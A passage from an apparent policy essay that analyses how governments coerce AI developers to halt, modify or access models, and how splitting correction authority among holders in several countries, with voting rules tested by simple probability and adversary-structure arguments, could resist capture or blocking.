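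This would give a developer a good legal reason to refuse a secret change to a government model, which is probably more useful than the model's own refusal. It would not protect the public versions of the model, and it would not protect anyone if Congress approved the abuse.

### Open weights and copies beyond the developer's reach

Publishing a model's weights removes most of a government's reason to coerce its developer over that model. The developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded, and users who distrust a new version can keep the old one.

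Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights suit governments because a government that has the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or finances, and no company can take the model away. Grogan also wrote that open models had caught up with the best closed ones, though Kimi K3's results in July 2026 suggest they still trailed in hacking.

With open weights, the Pentagon could have trained away Claude's refusals without asking Anthropic for anything. Grogan presents this as an advantage, but it is worrying for anyone who fears misuse by the state. Publishing a model protects its users from a government that acts through the developer, but it doesn't protect people whose government uses its own copy against them. It also gives the model to every other government and to criminals.

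Once a model is published, nobody can correct every copy. If researchers discovered that it could help people make a biological weapon, the developer could release a safer version, but anyone planning an attack would keep the original. Supporters of publishing models reply that many people can study an open model and find its flaws sooner. Finding flaws sooner helps when users want the fix, as they usually do with a security bug, but not when the danger comes from the users.

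*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, suggests putting some of the controls in hardware. Chips could enforce rules on any model they ran, even one with published weights. Most chips don't yet offer full control of this kind. Whoever set the rules would also become a new target for coercion, so a government that wanted to halt a model could go to the chipmaker instead of the developer.

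A more limited option is to give full copies of the model to a few trusted institutions, such as allied governments or research institutes, on computers the developer can't reach. The Pentagon's copies of Claude already work like this. However, *DICOMPUTE* (2026) points out that a model on local machines may still depend on a foreign login service, encryption keys held elsewhere, or a remote control system. An institution could test for such dependencies by disconnecting its copy from all outside networks for a week and checking that it still worked.

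Each institution with a full copy could also misuse it, lose it to thieves, or refuse a necessary repair. With ten copies in ten countries, the developer would have to persuade ten institutions to install an urgent fix. The institutions might accept that for a model that translates documents or reads medical scans, because losing access could do more harm than an unfixed flaw. But for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, one stolen copy could be worse than a few weeks without the service.

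## What the cases share, and when spreading authority lowers the risk

In each of the eleven cases below, a government tried to use a company's control over a system. "Access" covers both the data the system holds and the terms on which someone may use the system.

| Case | Power sought | Means | Secrecy | Court review | Second government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT's records, 2001 | Access | American subpoenas | Secret until 2006 | None before the press reports | EU won conditions in 2010 | SWIFT supplied the data |
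| Lavabit, 2013 | Access | Court order, daily fines | Gag order | Appeal court upheld the fines only | No visible role | Owner gave up the keys and closed the service |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Modify | Court order | Public | FBI withdrew before a ruling | No visible role | FBI got in without Apple |
| SWIFT and Iran, 2018 | Halt | Threat of sanctions | Public | None | EU law forbade compliance | SWIFT suspended the banks |
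| TikTok, 2020–26 | Modify | Sale-or-ban law | Public | Supreme Court upheld the law | China could refuse an export licence | A new venture retrains the American copy |
| Smart Voting, 2021 | Halt | Threats to local staff | Partly private | None | No visible role | Apple and Google removed the app |
| ICANN and .ru, 2022 | Halt | Request without legal force | Public | None | US gave no order | ICANN refused |
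| Telegram, 2024 | Access | Founder's arrest | Public | Judges ran the investigation | No visible role | Telegram disclosed more user data |
| Apple and Britain, 2025 | Modify | Statutory notice | Secret until a leak | Hearing due in 2027 | US pressure narrowed the demand | Apple withdrew the feature in Britain |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Access | Lost business, supply-chain label | Public | Two courts disagreed | No visible role | Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer |
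| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Halt | Export-control letter | Letter unpublished, but Anthropic announced it | No ruling before the controls ended | Allies protested | Offline for 18 days, then new safeguards |

### Quick halts and slow changes

The public knows about these cases because a company resisted, a newspaper found out, or the government acted openly. If a government has secretly made a developer alter a product and nobody has talked, the case can't appear in the table, so the table is a poor guide to how often secret modification succeeds.

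In the cases on record, governments got services shut off much faster than they got them changed. Anthropic took two models offline within five hours, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks on the day American sanctions returned. Apple and Google removed Smart Voting the morning after officials threatened their staff. The FBI never got the software it demanded from Apple, and TikTok's American recommender changed hands more than five years after the first order to sell. The one shutdown demand that failed was Ukraine's request that ICANN remove .ru, but Ukraine had no way to punish ICANN for refusing.

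A halt can also lead to a change, as it did with Fable's safeguards, so any plan that guards modification but leaves halting to one company has a gap.

Courts seldom ruled before a company had to decide. Judge Lin acted fastest, suspending the measures against Anthropic within a month. But Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon had also told its offices on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled on the designation under the other statute.

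A second government made a difference when it had its own reason to object and could make the first take the objection seriously, as the United States did over Apple and China did over TikTok. The EU lost in 2018 even though it had a law supporting SWIFT.

Secrecy mattered most when it kept possible allies from learning of the state's demand. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that the details of any special access scheme would probably become public anyway. The Apple notice did leak within weeks, but the SWIFT subpoenas stayed secret for over four years.

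In almost every case one company, or one person, could give the government what it wanted. SWIFT's board of 25 is the main exception, and the United States could threaten most of its directors in the same way. ICANN's key holders have never faced an order from the American government. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether dividing authority over an AI model would work, so it helps to start with a simple model of coercion.

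### The chance of capture and the chance of blocking

A government *captures* a scheme if it can make enough holders approve a correction it wants. It *blocks* the scheme if it can make enough holders refuse a correction that the others want, such as an urgent repair. Suppose each holder yields to the government with probability 0.1, independently of the others. This figure is invented, but it lets us compare different rules.

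With a sole holder, the government has a 0.1 chance of capture and the same chance of blocking. If five holders can each act alone, the government needs only one of them. All five hold out with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance of capture rises to 0.41. If three of the five must agree, the chance falls to

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four, and all five holders yield. The same calculation for each possible rule gives:

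| Holders who must agree | Chance of capture | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| All 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

With five holders, the government needs to coerce only one to force an action if any one may act, or to block an action if all must agree. Requiring three of five is the only rule here that cuts both risks by about a factor of ten compared with a sole holder. Requiring two or four of five also lowers both risks, but each lowers one of them only slightly.

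Blocking is probably easier than the table suggests, because a frightened holder only has to do nothing. If each holder has a 0.3 probability of yielding to a demand to refuse, the government has a 0.16 probability of blocking a three-of-five scheme, which is still lower than the 0.3 for a sole holder.

A majority rule helps only if each holder is more likely to resist than to yield. If each holder has a 0.5 probability of yielding, a three-of-five rule is as safe as a single holder. At 0.6, the government captures the scheme with probability 0.68, so five weak institutions are worse than one. A developer with good lawyers and plenty of money might well be harder to coerce than a small foreign institute that depends on an annual grant, so replacing the developer with five such institutes could increase the risk.

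### Holders who answer to the same government

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that the holders yield independently. Suppose three of the five have their offices in one country, whose government has a 0.1 chance of making all three yield together. Under a three-of-five rule, that government captures the scheme with probability 0.1, the same as if there were only one holder. It can also block every correction with the same probability, since the other two holders can't form a quorum.

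Now put two holders in country A, two in country B and one in country C. Each government can coerce at most two holders, so none can reach the three needed to command a correction or to block one. Any two governments together reach at least three holders and can do both. If each government coerces its own holders with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and they all want the same thing, they capture the scheme with probability

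3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

That is worse than the 0.009 for five independent holders, and the same as for three holders in three countries with a two-of-three rule. The extra holders in A and B still help against bribery and theft, where an attacker has to win over people one at a time.

### A test for any scheme

Cryptographers have a general way of describing this problem. Early work on secure multi-party computation limited how many parties could cheat. *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 1997) instead considered which groups of parties might cheat together. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 2018) defines an adversary structure as a collection of such groups that also includes every subset of each group. The structure satisfies Q² if no two of its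 groups together include all the parties.

For correction authority, each group is one government's reach, meaning the holders that government can coerce. A scheme can be safe from both capture and blocking by any single government only if no two governments together reach every holder. To prove this by contradiction, suppose a scheme is safe in both ways, but governments A and B together reach every holder.

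1. A cannot block the scheme, so the holders outside A's reach must form a quorum.
2. B reaches all of those holders, because A and B together reach everyone.
3. B can therefore coerce a quorum and capture the scheme, which contradicts the assumption that it was safe.

The argument holds for any number of holders and any voting rule. Conversely, if no two governments can together coerce every holder, there is a rule that no single government can block or capture. It lets a group of holders act whenever the group includes everyone outside some one government's reach. No government can block action, because the holders beyond its reach can always act on their own. To capture the rule, a government B would have to coerce everyone outside some government A's reach, but then A and B would together reach everyone, which the condition rules out.

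A partnership between two countries therefore always fails the test. If an American and a Chinese institution shared authority over a model, one government could act alone, or each could veto the other. A mutual veto might be acceptable for changes to the model, but then neither country could count on being able to repair it.

An arrangement that looks hopeless can also meet the condition. Suppose three of five holders are in country A, one is in B and one is in C. Requiring any three holders to agree is a bad rule here, because A's government can capture the scheme. But no two governments reach all five holders, so some safe rule must exist. One is to give each country a single vote, cast only when all its holders agree, and to require two of the three votes. If the holders in B and C were in the same country, that country's government and A's would together reach everyone, and no rule would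 work.

Counting how many holders a government can reach isn't always enough. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) gives an example with 14 parties where an adversary can corrupt 11 of them and the condition still holds. The adversary must leave one of seven particular groups of three untouched, and any two of these groups share a member. A scheme could apply the same idea by letting any of the seven groups act, but its designers would need to know exactly whom each government could coerce, which nobody knows with confidence about real institutions. Hirt (2016) also notes in *Compact Adversary Structures* that the number of dangerous groups can grow exponentially with the number of parties.

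Designers can more easily check one government at a time, by listing the holders it can't coerce and asking whether any other single government could coerce all of them. If one could, the scheme fails.

### Different rules for halting and modifying

Since a wrongful halt is usually easier to undo than a secret change, it makes sense to require fewer holders to halt a model than to change it. Suppose there are five holders in five countries, and each government can coerce only the holder in its own country. Any two holders may halt the model, but four must agree to change it.

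Both rules pass the test, since one government with one holder can neither force nor prevent either action. If governments cooperated, two could force a halt or block a modification, but forcing a modification would take four. If two blocked a legitimate repair, the remaining holders could still halt the faulty model, so the strict rule for modifications is less dangerous than it would be without the halt rule.

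The same rules work badly if two of the five holders are in country A, two are in a second country and one is in a third. Country A's government could then halt the model by itself or veto any change to it. Requiring three of the five holders to agree, whether to halt the model or to change it, would be safer, even though this treats a temporary stop and a permanent change alike.

The June 2026 order also shows why a loose rule for halting needs a time limit. If two governments could keep a model offline indefinitely, they could demand changes in return for restoring it, and the holders in other countries might vote for those changes to get the model back. One solution is for a halt by two holders to expire after three days unless a third confirms it, and for the same two to need new evidence to renew it. A dangerous model might come back online while the others were still deliberating, but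 that risk seems acceptable if three days is enough to test the danger. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the period should probably be longer.

Decisions about access fall in between. Cutting off one suspected criminal shouldn't require a meeting of five institutions, but cutting off a country resembles a halt for everyone who lives there, so the rule for halts could apply to that too.

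### Allies and shared dependence

Governments that cooperate closely count as one for this test. If A and B in the 2-2-1 arrangement are allies and want the same correction, together they reach four of the five holders. In 2012 the United States and the EU both wanted SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, so European law gave SWIFT no reason to refuse.

The test also applies to alliances. To withstand any two governments acting together, a scheme needs holders in at least five countries, so that no two pairs of governments can reach every holder between them. Withstanding any *m* governments takes at least 2*m* + 1 countries, assuming that each government can reach only the holders in its own country. Nobody can be sure in advance which governments will cooperate, but five countries that already share intelligence and weapons programmes would be a poor choice.

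Economic dependence can defeat the scheme even when the other governments are hostile to the coercion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one government gains power over all five holders at once, perhaps because they all need its chips. The chance of capturing a three-of-five scheme then becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.058.

Using seven holders and requiring four lowers this only to about 0.053, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 0.05. The money would be better spent on making two or three of the holders independent of that supplier.

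Making only one holder independent isn't enough to protect against both capture and blocking. If the United States could coerce four holders through chips or dollars, the fifth would still live under another government, and the two governments together could coerce all five. For each powerful government, the scheme needs holders whom that government can't coerce and who don't all live under the same other government. China and its suppliers might provide some of that independence from the United States, but an institution that relied on Chinese chips instead of American ones would come within China's reach.

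### Secret capture over time

The calculations so far assume a single attempt at coercion, but a government could coerce one holder this year and another the next, while the first kept quiet. If each holder yields with probability 0.1 every year and never recovers, the chance that at least three of five have yielded reaches about 0.33 after five years. If the scheme replaced all five holders every year, and every replacement started free of pressure, the chance of capture over the five years would be about 0.04. Replacing them that often would lose a lot of expertise, so a staggered rotation might be a reasonable compromise.

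A scheme could also require each holder to report threats to the others, but a legal gag may forbid this. Holders in other countries can still refuse to sign a change until they have tested it themselves. Requiring every approval to be public would also help, because a government would have to explain any suspicious vote that people noticed.

Public approvals also guard against contradictory changes. A government that controls some holders can make them approve one change with one group and a conflicting change with another. In the 2-2-1 scheme, A's two holders could do this with C's holder and then with one of B's, giving each group the required three approvals. Smith and Stiglic describe similar limits on secure-computation protocols in which cheats can send different messages to different people. Without a reliable way to broadcast to everyone, the strongest protocols withstand active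 cheats only if the cheats make up less than a third of the parties. Reliable broadcast raises the limit to half, with a tiny chance of error. For correction authority, a public log could serve the same purpose, since all five holders would see the conflicting approvals and could refuse to let either change take effect.

### Emergencies

Dividing authority needn't make an emergency halt slower. If each of five holders independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, there is a 99% chance that at least two will answer in that time, a 94% chance that at least three will, and a 33% chance that all five will. A majority rule can therefore be more reliable than a single holder.

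However, a developer can have staff on duty all night, while outside holders may need days to decide whether a danger is real. They may also all be waiting for the same information from the developer.

An emergency power for the developer could solve this. Anthropic, for example, could halt its own model immediately while other institutions decided whether the halt should continue. Its government could then force the developer to impose short halts, so the time limit would have to apply to the developer as well. The developer shouldn't have a similar emergency power over modification, because a government could make it add a backdoor as part of an urgent repair. If a flaw made the model too dangerous to run while the holders tested the repair, the developer could keep it offline until they finished.

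### Governments that forbid the scheme

Every scheme also works only if the governments it is meant to restrain permit it, or at least overlook it. The American government could prohibit a developer from giving foreign institutions any authority over its models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the letter ending the June order lifted licence requirements for exporting the two models, transferring them within a country, and releasing them to foreigners. A similar order could stop a developer from sending part of a model to a foreign holder. It could also prevent the holder from testing a change before voting on it, as the June order did to the British institute that had helped to test Fable.

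Such a prohibition could arrive without much warning. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind an earlier rule on AI exports because the rule would have burdened American companies. Thirteen months later the department restricted Fable and Mythos with an order that Just Security called unprecedented in breadth.

Pentagon officials who already distrust Anthropic's control over future versions of Claude would also object to giving four foreign institutions a vote on them. A developer could offer the military a separate version outside the scheme, but that would leave the government's own use of AI unprotected.

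A government can also switch off the computers in its territory, and no voting rule lets foreign holders prevent that. To keep working after its home government shuts down those computers, a scheme needs working copies of the models, enough computing power, and people who can run them in other countries.

A government might still accept limits on its own power if it gained something in return. In 2016 the United States gave up its right to approve changes to the root zone, partly to keep the world on a single internet. It might similarly let allies share authority over an American model if they would otherwise buy Chinese models or build their own. It would be much more likely to let them approve changes to the versions they use than to give them a veto over the model it uses itself.
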